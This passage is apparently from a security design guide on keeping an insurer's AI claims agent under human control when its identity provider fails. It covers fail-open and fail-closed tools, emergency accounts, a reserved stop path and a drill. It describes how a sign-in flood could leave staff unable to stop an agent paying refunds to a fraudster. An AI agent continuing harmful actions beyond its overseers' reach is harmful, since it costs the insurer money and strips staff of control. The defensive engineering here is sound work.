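| Letters | Someone creates false drafts | Letters go out late | Open for new drafts from the office network, closed for reading old ones |
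| Refund | Money goes to a fraudster | Claimants wait for payment | Closed, while finance staff make urgent payments through the bank |

The letters tool can fail open only because a handler checks each draft before posting it. If the insurer later lets the agent post letters itself, the tool will have to fail closed.

An attacker who knows that a check fails open has a reason to overload it. People complain quickly when a check fails closed, but a failure that lets everyone through can go unnoticed, as METR's did. Any tool that fails open should therefore raise an alarm when it does.

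### Working through an outage

The exception for records and documents relies on cached decisions. When the identity provider approves a handler's access to a claim, the tool stores that approval with an expiry time. The tool uses it only if the provider doesn't respond, and never to override a refusal. A two-hour expiry would have outlasted the sign-in failure at Cloudflare, but it would also let a handler dismissed during the outage keep reading her open claims for up to two hours. The insurer therefore needs each tool to have a list of blocked people, which staff can update directly. The refund tool should not use cached decisions.

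A second authorization server that the tools already trust can keep new logins working if the first one fails. It needs its own signing key and should run on a different network. It must also receive every revocation, or an agent that the insurer has just disabled could get a new access token from it. The insurer has to test it at full load, since Microsoft's trouble followed a routine switch between gateways. Staff should update one server and wait before updating the other, because the second server can't help if both load the same faulty settings. The drawback is that this adds a second signing key that a thief could use to create credentials.

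If both issuers fail, staff need an emergency account that depends on neither. The insurer can keep the account's credential on a hardware key in a sealed envelope, require two people to open it, and raise an alarm whenever anyone uses the account. The account should let staff stop agents and repair the login system, but not issue refunds. After each use, the insurer should replace the credential and undo temporary changes. After the Cloudflare outage, Krebs on Security (2025) listed questions for affected companies, including who approved emergency changes and whether workarounds had become permanent.

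### When nobody can reach the stop button

Suppose an attacker floods the page where the insurer's staff sign in. The claims agent keeps working because it proves its identity with a certificate instead. Staff can't sign in to disable it, even if it has started paying refunds to a fraudster. At one £500 refund a minute, a 40-minute flood would cost the insurer £20,000. The denial of service has caused a loss of governance, and failing closed doesn't stop the refunds because the refund tool can still reach the issuer.

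*Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two attacks of this kind. An attacker can disable the system that shows supervisors what the AI is doing, so they no longer understand its behaviour. If the supervisors work remotely, an attacker can instead flood their network so that they can't intervene. The paper recommends monitoring and filtering traffic, but its analysis is theoretical. The insurer still needs a way to stop the agent if the filtering fails.

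The stop path therefore needs three things of its own:

- **Identity:** Staff should be able to stop agents with the emergency account, without the usual login page.
- **Capacity:** The gateway should reserve some for stop commands, or a runaway agent's requests could delay the command to stop it.
- **Network route:** A mobile connection to the cloud provider's management console, for example, would survive a flood on the office line.

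An attacker who steals the stop credential could shut down the service, so the credential should only be able to stop agents. Restarting them should need the usual approval.

The insurer can also make the agent stop by default. Every five minutes, a supervisor's program could renew the agent's permission to pay, and the refund tool would refuse payments once that permission expired. If supervisors lost contact, payments would stop within five minutes. An attacker could then stop refunds by cutting off the supervisors, but late refunds do less harm than fraudulent ones. The renewal has to depend on the supervisors' own connection, because a program running beside the agent would keep renewing the permission while they were locked out.

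### Switching off the identity provider

The insurer can find out what depends on its identity provider by switching it off in a drill on test systems:

1. A tester blocks all connections to the provider while test agents are running and some handlers have signed in. Every five minutes, she tries each tool as a signed-in handler, as a handler who hasn't signed in, and as the claims agent. She compares the results with the table of what each tool should do.
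2. She repeats the test with a provider that takes 30 seconds to answer. Waiting requests can fill the gateway, so a slow provider may do more damage than a dead one.
3. She restores the provider but blocks the staff login page. At a time she hasn't announced, she tells the staff on duty that the claims agent is paying the wrong account, and measures how long it takes them to stop the last payment.
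4. She unblocks the page and has every handler sign in at once, to see whether the backlog causes another outage.

Suppose the refund tool refuses every payment in the first test, as it should, but the records tool still opens files after three hours, so it isn't enforcing the two-hour expiry. In the third test, the staff take 34 minutes to stop the agent, which at one £500 refund a minute would have cost £17,000. They spend 26 of those minutes getting to the emergency key, because the card reader on the door to the safe room uses the same login page.
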